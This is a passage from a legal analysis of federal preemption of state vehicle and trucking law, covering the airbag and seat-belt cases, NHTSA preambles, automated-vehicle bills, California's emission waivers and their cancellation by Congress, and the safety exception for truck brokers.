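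In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Honda 5–4. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, first held that the express preemption clause did not bar the suit, because the savings clause would have few common law cases to save if every verdict counted as a state "standard". The word "standard" supported this reading. The pesticide law in *Durnell* instead preempts state "requirements", a word the Court has interpreted to include tort duties.

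Breyer then held that the savings clause did not protect the suit from conflict preemption. He read the words "does not exempt" as ruling out only the defense that compliance with a federal standard automatically ends the case, even if the standard is just a minimum. He did not read them as protecting a suit that would frustrate the purpose of a federal standard. He doubted that Congress would have wanted the statute to let state law defeat the federal standards it authorized.

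The remaining question was whether this suit would frustrate Standard 208. The department had estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, and it worried that they could injure children and others sitting out of position. It also feared a public backlash. In the 1970s, cars that would not start until people buckled up had proved so unpopular that Congress forbade the department to require them. The department therefore wanted a gradual phase-in and a mix of devices, to gather data on what worked, let costs fall and win the public over. A tort duty to install airbags would have required them in every similar car at once, and the majority concluded that this conflicted with the federal plan. It gave some weight to the federal government's brief, which took the same view.

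### The dissent

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, replied that Standard 208 set minimum percentages. Honda could have put an airbag in every 1987 Accord without breaking the rule, and the department would have welcomed it. They argued that a verdict encouraging carmakers to install airbags sooner would not have obstructed a program whose goal was passive restraints in all cars.

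Stevens also objected to how the majority found the conflict. The text of Standard 208 did not mention tort suits, so the majority relied on the department's 1984 commentary and on what its lawyers told the Court years later. He argued that an agency that wants to displace state law should say so in the rulemaking, so that the states can comment before the rule takes effect. Otherwise judges could use federal law as a means of "imposing their own ideas of tort reform on the States". The majority answered that a formal statement was unnecessary where the conflict was clear from the record.

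The majority was probably right about what the department wanted in 1984, but it is less clear that Geier's suit threatened that goal. By the time of her crash the phase-in was over, and no verdict could have changed the mix of devices in 1987 models. The majority answered that courts must assume companies follow their state law duties when they design a car, rather than simply waiting to pay damages. That rule is sensible, since without it a company could almost never show a conflict with tort law. But it treats a jury's later judgment about one car as if it had been a requirement that the whole industry already knew about.

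### The missing shoulder belt in *Williamson*

Lower courts had to decide how broadly *Geier* applied. Many federal standards give carmakers a choice, and a suit that faults a company's choice always makes that choice more costly. If that were enough to create a conflict with federal law, the savings clause would protect very little.

Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash while wearing a lap belt in an aisle seat of her family's Mazda minivan. Her husband and daughter, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. By then Standard 208 required lap-and-shoulder belts in rear seats next to the doors, but let carmakers install either those or lap belts in rear inner seats. The California courts held that *Geier* barred the family's suit because a successful suit would have taken that choice away.

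The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), with Justice Kagan not taking part. Breyer wrote this opinion too. In both cases, the company had picked an option that Standard 208 allowed, and the plaintiff claimed that it should have picked the safer one.

The result changed because the department had a different reason for allowing the choice. In 1984 it wanted a variety of devices because it thought that would make people safer in the long run. In 1989, when it wrote the rule on rear belts, it thought shoulder belts were safer and did not fear a public backlash against them. It declined to require them in inner seats mainly because they would not be worth the cost there. It also noted that a belt stretched across an aisle could get in passengers' way, but it encouraged carmakers to solve that problem. Preserving the choice was therefore not a significant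 objective of the 1989 rule, and a verdict that took the choice away would not frustrate the rule's purpose.

Breyer reasoned that an agency's judgment about cost was not enough to bar tort suits, because agencies weigh costs in a great many rules. If suits were barred whenever an agency decided that a stricter rule was too expensive, nearly every federal standard would become a maximum, and the savings clause would preserve almost no suits. The federal government again agreed with the result, and this time its lawyers argued in support of the plaintiffs.

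Justice Thomas agreed that the family could sue, but only because the savings clause allowed it. He complained that the only difference between the two cases was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. His complaint fairly describes the test's weakness. A carmaker can learn from Standard 208 what it may install, but to find out whether it can be sued for installing it, it must read the regulator's explanations and predict which objectives a court will consider significant. In practice, though, *Williamson* made the savings clause much stronger, because few standards have a history like that of the 1984 rule.

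### Preemption by preamble

Between the two decisions, NHTSA tried to supply the evidence of intent that courts would look for. In several rulemakings from 2005 to 2008, it asserted that its standards would preempt tort suits. It usually did so in the preamble, an explanation published with a rule but not part of the regulation itself.

The best-known example concerned roofs. A standard from the early 1970s required a roof to withstand 1.5 times the vehicle's weight. In August 2005 NHTSA proposed raising this to 2.5 times, and wrote in the preamble that the new rule would preempt all conflicting state common law requirements. NHTSA argued that a heavier roof could raise a vehicle's center of gravity and make it more likely to roll over, so a jury that demanded more strength might upset the agency's balance between the risks of roof collapse and rollover.

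The theory in the 2005 preamble followed the reasoning of *Geier*, and the engineering concern was real. But the theory depended on NHTSA having found the right balance. For a 4,000-pound SUV, the existing standard required a roof that could bear 6,000 pounds, and the proposal would have required 10,000. NHTSA's final rule of 2009 required 12,000. Had NHTSA adopted the proposal unchanged, the theory would have barred a family from suing over a roof that failed at 11,000 pounds, which NHTSA soon decided was too weak.

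The Supreme Court undermined the practice in March 2009 in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a case about drug labels. Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth, the manufacturer, had not warned adequately about that method. Wyeth cited the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of the label and a 2006 preamble in which the FDA declared that its approval preempted suits like Levine's.

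The Court ruled for Levine 6–3 and gave the preamble no weight. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2000, it had said the rule would not preempt state law. It then announced the opposite in the preamble, without giving the states a chance to comment. The preamble also reversed the FDA's long-held view that tort suits helped the agency by exposing dangers it had missed. The Court said the weight it gives an agency's views on preemption depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive they are. It distinguished *Geier*, where the evidence of a conflict came from the history of the rule itself.

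When NHTSA issued the final roof rule at the end of April, it dropped the claim of preemption and said it did not foresee any state tort requirements that might conflict with the rule. On May 20, President Obama directed agencies not to assert preemption in a preamble unless they also put it in the regulation and had a sound legal basis for it. He also told them to review the rules they had issued over the previous ten years and correct unjustified claims of preemption.

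The memorandum bound only the executive branch, and a later president could withdraw it. *Wyeth* is a more lasting obstacle, and *Loper Bright* has since strengthened it. NHTSA can still write a standard that truly depends on limiting carmakers' choices, as the 1984 rule did, but it must show why in the rulemaking.

### Bills to reverse the savings clause

Truck manufacturers and their allies have since asked Congress for the protection that NHTSA could not give them. In May 2026 Representative Brian Mast filed an amendment to a transportation bill, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). It would replace "does not exempt" in the savings clause with "exempts", and limit the exemption to liability "for failure to exceed such standard". Another amendment filed with the committee would have shielded companies that complied with certain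 standards from punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim.

In August, senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, a separate bill with the same aim as Mast's amendment. Congressman Flood's office announced a House version. The American Trucking Associations argue that juries are in effect setting stricter standards than NHTSA's, years after a company built the vehicle.

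The complaint about hindsight has some merit, because a company can't redesign a trailer it sold ten years ago, and two juries may disagree about what it should have done. But the bill would bar the *Williamson* suit, even though the government told the Supreme Court that the suit did not interfere with its standard. It would also make people wait for NHTSA to act. The agency left the required roof strength at one and a half times a vehicle's weight for more than three decades, during which a lawsuit was the main way to hold a carmaker responsible for a roof that met the standard but was unreasonably weak. Suits over a defective weld or a broken part would survive, because they don't depend on showing that the company should have exceeded a federal standard.

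### Automated vehicles

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while states have licensed drivers, registered cars and written traffic laws. That division is harder to maintain when software does the driving, because a rule about the driver is then also a rule about how the vehicle performs.

States have been able to act because the 1966 preemption clause applies only where a federal standard is in effect, and NHTSA had no standard for how automated vehicles should drive. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Once such a standard takes effect, states will be able to keep only identical standards on the same aspect of performance, even if Congress passes no new law.

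The main House bill on automated cars, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would go further. It would require the manufacturer of an automated driving system to prepare a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. If the safety case covers the required topics, no state could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" making the vehicle, selling it or introducing it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would give the safety case to NHTSA only on request, so a state law could become unenforceable before any federal official had read it. In *Geier*, by contrast, the suit was preempted by a standard that the department had issued after a public rulemaking.

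The bill lists what it would leave to the states:

- traffic laws and vehicle registration
- safety and emissions inspections
- congestion management
- insurance
- generally applicable consumer protection laws
- environmental laws

A separate provision preserves state laws on dealers, repair and service. It omits driver licensing, which was on the list in a 2017 bill of the same name that passed the House.

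The omission matters if a state requires a licensed human in every robotaxi. The state could argue that it is regulating how vehicles operate on its roads and does not prohibit anyone from making or selling them. The robotaxi company could answer that it runs its own fleet and sells no cars, so a rule that keeps its driverless vehicles off the road prohibits, at least in part, their introduction into commerce. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the clause as preventing states from "restricting" such vehicles, which is closer to the company's reading. The clause itself is narrower, but an express exemption for licensing would have given the state a much safer argument.

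The bill would also bar states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, except under a law identical to the federal one. States would instead get access to a federal database, under federal confidentiality rules. The ban covers only crashes that meet the bill's definition, so a state could apparently still require reports on minor crashes, such as a scraped bumper, but not set its own rules for reporting fatal ones.

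The bill repeats the 1966 wording on tort suits. Compliance with its safety case and crash reporting rules "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Since *Geier*, that wording has not been enough to stop a conflict preemption defense. If a robotaxi without a steering wheel stalled on a railroad crossing, an injured passenger might claim that the company should have installed manual controls. The bill forbids NHTSA to require such controls in fully automated vehicles that meet certain conditions. The company would argue that Congress deliberately left manufacturers free to omit them, as the department had deliberately allowed cars without airbags. The passenger would answer that Congress only removed a federal requirement, and that nothing suggests it wanted a mix of designs for the sake of safety. *Williamson* favors the passenger, but Congress could avoid the dispute by providing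 that the act does not preempt tort claims on any ground.

Reversing the 1966 savings clause would put passengers in a worse position. The bill would require NHTSA to issue a safety standard that requires a completed safety case. If complying with a standard barred suits for failing to exceed it, a company could argue that it had met the standard by writing the safety case, even if the car then drove badly.

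Self-driving trucks are covered in a different bill. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, proposed in 2025, would have set federal rules for them, and in 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee put its own version into the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill. The committee's version directs the department to write a safety standard within two years and requires a human on board when a truck carries certain hazardous materials (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). It would also confirm that the existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws extends to automated trucks.

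None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act 12–11 in February, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* lists no action after that vote. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected an eventual bipartisan agreement, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. The transportation bill cleared its committee 62–2 in May, but Congress then extended the existing transportation law only until December 11, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January must start over.

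Advocates of transportation reform want the incoming Democratic majority to abandon the transportation bill. But Representative Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the committee, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The provisions on automated trucks therefore have a better chance of returning in 2027 than the SELF DRIVE Act's broader limits on the states.

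## California's vehicle emission waivers: a carve-out that needs federal permission

The Safety Act of 1966 overrides state vehicle standards only where a federal one exists, but the Clean Air Act forbids states from setting any emission standard for new vehicles without a waiver. Only California can get a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant unless it makes one of three findings. Other states may then copy California's standards. In half a century, the EPA granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one. But in June 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers through a fast-track procedure meant for federal regulations, and in 2026 the EPA sent Congress six more.

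### How the waiver works

California began statewide work on vehicle pollution in 1957. Congress first regulated vehicle emissions in 1965, in a law that did not mention preemption, and other states then began acting too. Carmakers feared having to meet a different standard in each state, so in 1967 Congress preempted every state except California, as Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Senator George Murphy of California had told his colleagues that the state would serve as "a testing agent" for pollution controls and that the whole country would benefit from the research. The first federal emission standards borrowed heavily from California's.

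Section 209 of the act does not name California. It covers any state that had adopted emission standards of its own before March 30, 1966, and only California had. To get a waiver, the state must determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. A looser limit on one pollutant is therefore acceptable if the whole package protects people as well. The EPA then holds a hearing and "shall" grant the waiver unless it finds that:

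- California's determination is arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it has no reasonable basis
- California does not need its standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions"
- the standards are inconsistent with another section of the act, which mainly requires that manufacturers get enough time to develop the technology

Opponents of a waiver bear the burden of proof, and the EPA may not refuse one merely because it considers California's policy unwise.

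In 1977 Congress added section 177, which lets other states enforce California's standards without asking the EPA. Those states must copy California's standards exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards. By May 2025 seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimated that the states following these standards accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations and 25 percent of new heavy vehicles.

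### Reversals over greenhouse gases

Waivers became contentious when California sought to regulate greenhouse gases as well as smog. In March 2008 the EPA, under President George W. Bush, denied a waiver for the state's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. It reasoned that climate change is a global problem and so, unlike smog, did not make California's situation "compelling and extraordinary".

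The EPA reversed itself in July 2009, under President Obama. California's supporters had cited the effects of climate change on the state's ozone, snowmelt, water supply and wildfires. The EPA concluded that opponents had not shown why this evidence was insufficient. In January 2013 it granted another waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, which combined limits on smog and greenhouse gases with a requirement to sell zero-emission vehicles.

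In September 2019, under President Trump, the EPA withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. It repeated the argument from 2008 and added that a separate federal statute preempts state rules "related to" fuel economy, since carmakers cut carbon dioxide largely by making cars burn less fuel. This second argument resembled the banks' case against California's financial privacy law, SB 1, because in both a carve-out in one statute did not protect the state from another.

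The EPA restored the full waiver in March 2022, under President Biden. Section 209 does not mention withdrawing waivers, and the agency questioned whether it had the authority to withdraw one so many years after granting it. It also questioned whether the 2019 decision had properly considered environmental conditions in California.

The 2019 withdrawal had less effect on the cars than on California's legal authority. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already invested in cleaner fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing.

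Those investments also kept the courts from deciding what "compelling and extraordinary conditions" means. When fuel producers challenged the 2022 decision, the D.C. Circuit held that they could not sue on this ground, because nothing showed that carmakers would change their plans if the waiver disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed in 2025, finding that striking down California's rules would likely increase fuel sales at least somewhat. The case is back in the D.C. Circuit but on hold. The EPA told the court in March 2026 that it might take steps that would make a ruling unnecessary.

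### The resolutions of June 2025

Congress cancelled three newer waivers, one granted in 2023 and two in December 2024. Advanced Clean Cars II would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in California by 2035. Advanced Clean Trucks required zero-emission models to make up 40 to 75 percent of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck. The third program, Omnibus, limited heavy-duty engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

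Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution that the president signs. The Senate may debate the resolution for no more than ten hours, which prevents a filibuster, so the resolution needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The agency may not reissue the rule "in substantially the same form" unless a later statute allows it.

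In February 2025 the EPA sent the three waivers to Congress as rules, reversing a position it had held for almost three decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, disagreed in March. It explained that a rule sets general principles for the future, while an order settles a particular case. It considered a waiver an order because the EPA applies existing criteria to decide whether one state may enforce its own standards. The GAO added that the act would not cover a waiver even if it were a rule, because the act excludes rules "of particular applicability" and a waiver is addressed only to California.

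The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed with the GAO. Several senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so on May 21 the Senate adopted a new interpretation of its procedures that made the resolutions eligible for the fast track. It passed all three by narrow margins, and President Trump signed them on June 12. Toyota, General Motors and other automakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026).

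The EPA defends its new position by pointing to the waivers' "prospective, national effects" in the states that copy California. Those effects are real, but the EPA itself wrote in 2009 that a waiver directly determines only California's rights, and that any other effects come from other laws, such as section 177. The oil industry's trade groups relied on that view at the time, though refiners later argued that a waiver is a rule. The GAO's reading fits the statute better, because Congress told the EPA to judge California's requests one by one.

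### Can a court undo the resolutions?

California and ten states that had copied its standards sued in federal court in California on the day Trump signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that the EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext and that Congress violated the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The government replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

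Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's motion to dismiss the case on February 19, 2026. The government's lawyer pointed out that Congress could have preempted California's standards outright, and asked why disapproving the waivers should be any worse. Gilliam told California's lawyer that no court had ever struck down a federal law on the state's Tenth Amendment theory, but he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). He expected an appeals court to make the final decision.

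The government probably has the better case on whether the cancellations are valid. Both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any other statute, and courts rarely second-guess how the Senate applies its own procedures. California may have a stronger case on future waivers. The ban on reissuing a cancelled measure applies to a "rule", so if a waiver is not a rule, a future EPA could argue that it may grant a similar one.

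Trade groups and Texas have also tried to join the case. Thirteen corn growers' associations asked to help defend the resolutions because gasoline contains ethanol made from corn, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. Gilliam denied all their requests in December 2025. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that three groups representing automakers and car dealers may join, and told Gilliam to reconsider six others. The case was still pending in early November.

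In 2025 the truck manufacturers Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo sued California's air regulator, arguing that the Clean Air Act preempts the state's truck standards now that the waivers are gone.

### The older waivers

On June 12, 2026, a year after Trump signed the resolutions, the EPA sent Congress four more waiver decisions: the 2009 and 2013 waivers, the 2022 restoration, and a waiver for the small engines in lawn mowers and leaf blowers. In July it added two that covered ships at berth and harbor craft. The 2009 waiver was almost seventeen years old when the EPA submitted it, although the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit a rule before it takes effect.

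California sued again, in Washington, D.C., where it had to overcome a clause in the Congressional Review Act that bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter". At a hearing in August, Judge Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide what's the final rule, what's an order", but she also questioned whether she could hear the case (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*).

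On September 2 she ruled for California and ordered the EPA to do everything in its control to restore the situation that existed before June. She reasoned that courts may not review the EPA's decision to send a report to Congress, but may review its decision to reclassify an order as a rule, because a different statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, defines those terms. Reclassification also removed a protection California had as the holder of a waiver, which counts as a license. Before an agency begins to revoke a license, the holder generally has a right to written notice and a chance to correct any problem. An agency repealing a rule doesn't have to offer that chance to correct.

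The EPA argues that there was only one step, since its determination that the waivers are rules was part of the report. The argument is serious because the agency had little reason to reclassify the waivers except to send them to Congress. The EPA also cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted a bar on reviewing a "determination" to cover the decisions leading up to it. Howell answered that the immigration statute in that case had broader wording. She also warned that under the EPA's theory, an agency could escape review of any license or order by calling it a rule and sending it to Congress.

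Howell reached the same result on the ship and harbor craft waivers on September 11. Four days later the administration appealed the first ruling, while the House prepared to vote on the ship and harbor craft rules anyway, according to Shepardson's *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (2026). On November 4 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and other senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, calling it an intrusion on Congress's control of its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast track, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026).

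### Is a waiver the weakest kind of carve-out?

Until 2025, California's experience mostly suggested that a carve-out requiring a federal agency's permission was no weaker than one written into a statute. The one full denial of a waiver lasted sixteen months, and the partial withdrawal of 2019 lasted two and a half years. A waiver also settles in advance whether the Clean Air Act preempts a standard. Texas had no such assurance for its medical debt law, which a court struck down seven years after the state enacted it.

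The wording of section 209 explains much of this record. The EPA "shall" grant a waiver unless it can make a specific finding, so it must justify a denial, and its justifications have been open to challenge. California would have had much less protection if the statute had said the EPA "may" grant waivers.

The reversals of 2008 and 2019 showed that a waiver depends on who is president, but California could wait for the next president. The 2025 resolutions are worse for the state because they may prevent a future EPA from granting similar waivers. Repealing a carve-out written into a statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. A waiver is an agency decision, so the Senate can vote to cancel it by a simple majority if that majority is willing to treat it as a rule.

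Staying away from climate policy would not have been enough to protect California's programs from Congress. One of the three that Congress blocked was aimed at nitrogen oxides, which help form ground-level ozone. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new Republican administration, had listed ozone among the problems specific to California for which it would still allow waivers.

States that copy California's standards are even more exposed, because they may enforce only those for which California has a waiver. They lost their versions of the three programs when California did, even though the EPA had never ruled on any request from them. In February 2026 the EPA also repealed the finding that supported all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in court. If the repeal stands and California loses its older waivers, these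 states would have neither California's greenhouse gas standards for new cars nor federal ones. They could argue that the Clean Air Act should not preempt limits on emissions the EPA no longer regulates, but section 209 contains no such exception.

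## Trucking: what counts as a state safety rule

Unlike California's vehicle emission standards, state truck safety rules don't need federal permission. In 1994 Congress barred states from regulating the trucking business but exempted their authority over safety, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2002 and 2026. However, an older statute lets a federal agency override state truck safety laws, and in 2018 the agency used it against California's rules on drivers' breaks. A state law classified as a safety rule is therefore exempt from the 1994 ban, but the agency may be able to override it under the older statute.

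### The 1994 act and its exceptions

The federal government began regulating trucking companies' rates and services in 1935, which made it harder for new companies to enter the business. Congress loosened federal controls in 1980, but states kept many of their own. The Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994, which covers trucking despite its name, preempts state and local laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a motor carrier (a trucking company) "with respect to the transportation of property". A year later Congress extended the preemption to laws about brokers, which find trucking companies for businesses with goods to ship.

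The exceptions are in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Under the main one, the ban does not restrict a state's "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. States may also restrict trucks' routes because of their size, weight or hazardous cargo, and set minimum insurance requirements for carriers.

Without the safety exception, the ban could cover many ordinary safety rules. A state requirement for monthly brake inspections, for example, would take each truck off the road for a day a month, affecting both service and prices.

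### Tow trucks in Columbus

Columbus, Ohio, required tow-truck operators to get city licenses, pass city inspections, carry insurance, keep records and install certain equipment. An operator and a trade association sued. The ban applies to states and their "political subdivisions", such as cities, but the safety exception mentions only "a State". The Sixth Circuit concluded that Congress had left cities out of the exception.

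The Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in *Columbus v. Ours Garage & Wrecker Service, Inc.* (2002). Justice Ginsburg reasoned that cities get their power from their states, so a state's authority over safety normally includes the power to delegate it to a city. She also pointed out that the ban forbids cities to "enact or enforce" the laws it covers. If the exception left cities out, local officials could not enforce even their own state's safety laws.

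Justice Scalia, joined by Justice O'Connor, compared the act to a statute that bans football and soccer from the town green, allows both on Saturdays, and allows football on Mondays. Nobody would read that statute to allow soccer on Mondays. Scalia's reading of the act is the more natural one, and Ginsburg acknowledged that the argument had some force. She relied on the presumption against preemption, which many courts no longer apply to express preemption clauses, so the Court might decide the case differently today.

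On the day of the decision, the Supreme Court also vacated rulings against towing rules in San Antonio and Dallas, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Cole v. City of Dallas*.

The towing companies had argued that courts should read the act's exceptions narrowly because its purpose was deregulation. Ginsburg answered that Congress wanted to end *economic* regulation and had deliberately left safety regulation alone. But she added that the safety exception does not protect a local rule on prices, routes or services that is "not genuinely responsive to safety concerns."

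The Court did not explain how to tell whether a rule is genuinely responsive, and it left open whether Columbus's own rules were. A requirement that tow trucks have warning lights would surely pass. A cap of twenty licenses is harder to classify. The city might say that fewer tow trucks would race to accidents, while a company denied a license would say that the city was protecting the twenty license holders from competition. A court would have to decide how much evidence of danger to require, and the same problem could arise with AI laws.

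Cities no longer have to show that their rules on towing a car without its owner's consent are about safety. The act's exemption for this kind of towing originally covered only price regulation, but in 2015 Congress broadened it to cover regulation generally.

### Suing the broker after a crash

About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of U.S. freight shipments, choosing among more than 780,000 carriers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate that 91.5 percent of carriers operate ten trucks or fewer. A person hurt by a small carrier's truck may therefore want to sue the broker too, for carelessly choosing an unsafe carrier. Most states recognize such a claim.

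Everyone agreed that the 1994 act lets crash victims sue the trucking company, but federal appeals courts disagreed about suits against brokers. The Ninth Circuit in 2020 and the Sixth in 2025 held that the safety exception protects those suits. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held in 2023 that it does not. They considered a broker's connection to motor vehicles too indirect, since a broker neither owns the trucks nor hires the drivers.

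Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. C.H. Robinson, a large broker, had given the truck's load to a carrier called Caribe Transport II. Montgomery alleged that federal regulators had given Caribe only a "conditional" safety rating after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. The lower courts followed the Seventh Circuit's precedent and dismissed his claim against the broker.

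On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* that Montgomery could sue. Both sides accepted that states regulate safety through tort law as well as through statutes and regulations, so the Court had to decide only whether a duty to choose a carrier carefully is one "with respect to motor vehicles". Justice Barrett consulted dictionaries and concluded that "with respect to" means "concerns", as the Court had held in its case about the towed car. The duty to choose carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception covers it.

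Barrett relied on the ordinary meaning of the text and did not mention the presumption against preemption, so Montgomery's victory does not depend on a rule that the Court has been abandoning. The federal government had sided with the broker, while 29 states, including California and Texas, supported Montgomery.

### The objections to *Montgomery*

C.H. Robinson and the federal government warned that such a broad exception would leave little of the ban in force. Barrett replied that the exception covers only laws about motor vehicle safety, and that states still can't regulate matters such as carriers' prices or the highways they use when the law has no relationship to safety. Her example of prices is convincing, but a state could easily have a safety reason to keep trucks off a particular highway. Now that "with respect to motor vehicles" covers so much, the exception's main limit is the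 word "safety". The 2002 test, which asks whether a rule genuinely responds to safety concerns, is therefore more important, but Barrett did not develop it.

The brokers' best argument came from another part of the act, which preempts state regulation of brokers' services *within* a state and has no safety exception. Suppose a Chicago broker hires an unsafe carrier to take one load to Springfield, Illinois, and another to St. Louis, Missouri. Someone the truck hits on the way to St. Louis can sue the broker, but someone it hits on the way to Springfield apparently cannot. Yet Congress normally has more reason to displace state law on interstate trips than on local ones. Barrett conceded that the difference was hard to explain but wrote that accepting it was better than rewriting the statute.

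Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case was close. He noted that Congress requires trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry insurance for accidents, which suggests that it did not expect people to sue brokers. He thought the structure of trucking regulation outweighed this. The 1994 act deregulated the economics of trucking and largely left safety law in place. Federal rules require a broker to choose a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standards for the choice. If the act also barred tort suits, hardly any safety law would govern brokers' choices, even though truck accidents killed about 5,000 people in 2022. He doubted that Congress had meant to do that in such indirect language.

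This argument helps states where the federal government has not regulated. In the broadband cases, the FCC could not preempt state law because it lacked the power to regulate. Kavanaugh instead used the lack of federal safety rules as evidence of what Congress intended.

### What brokers can still argue

Montgomery must still prove that C.H. Robinson was careless. Kavanaugh stressed that a broker should win if it acted reasonably and chose a reputable carrier. He also acknowledged that brokers often can't judge carriers' safety well, and that even brokers that win their cases face legal and insurance costs, which consumers will partly pay.

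The Court assumed, without deciding, that the 1994 ban would cover a negligent hiring claim if there were no exception. That unresolved question matters for claims that are not about safety. If a business sued a broker for hiring a carrier that stole its goods, for example, the safety exception would probably not apply, so the business would have to argue that the ban does not cover its claim.

The exception also protects state law only from the ban in the 1994 act, so a suit could still fail because it conflicts with a federal regulation, as in *Geier*. Brokers have little basis for that defense now, because federal rules barely address how brokers choose carriers. If regulators wrote a detailed standard for checking carriers' safety records, a broker that followed it could argue that Congress or the agency wanted no stricter duty. Brokers may also ask Congress to change the law. Kavanaugh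 mentioned that possibility, and *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, from the law firm Steptoe & Johnson, discusses it.

### California's meal and rest breaks

The statute that California ran into, the Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984, gives the Secretary of Transportation power to review state laws "on commercial motor vehicle safety". States may enforce a law that has the same effect as a federal safety regulation but not one that is less stringent. They may enforce a stricter or additional law unless the secretary decides that it:

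- has no safety benefit
- is incompatible with the federal regulation
- would place an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce

States may exceed the federal standard unless the department makes at least one of these findings. In *Ours Garage*, the Supreme Court cited the department's power to block stricter state rules as a safeguard that could keep the safety exception from defeating the purpose of the 1994 act.

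California generally requires employers in most industries to provide a 30-minute meal break for every five hours of work and a 10-minute rest break for every four. Federal rules adopted in 2011 required most long-haul truck drivers to take one 30-minute break within their first eight hours on duty. In an example given by the American Trucking Associations (ATA), California's rules would have required 80 minutes of breaks by 5 p.m. for a driver who started at 7 a.m.

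In 2008, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which exercises the secretary's power, refused to preempt California's rules because it considered them general labor rules, not laws "on commercial motor vehicle safety". The industry then spent four years asking Congress to preempt them, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Agrees to Pre-Empt California Meal-and-Rest-Break Rules*, but the aviation bill it hoped to use became law in October 2018 without the provision. Less than two weeks before that, the ATA had petitioned the agency. Nineteen Democratic members of Congress objected that Congress had already debated the question for years, according to House Transportation Committee Democrats' *House and Senate Democrats Urge Secretary Chao to Reject Industry Bid* (2018).

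The agency reversed itself that December in *California's Meal and Rest Break Rules for Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2018). It now reasoned that a state law is "on commercial motor vehicle safety" if it covers an area that federal truck safety regulations address. Those regulations had required a break since 2011. Under this reasoning, it did not matter that California's rules also applied to many other kinds of workers.

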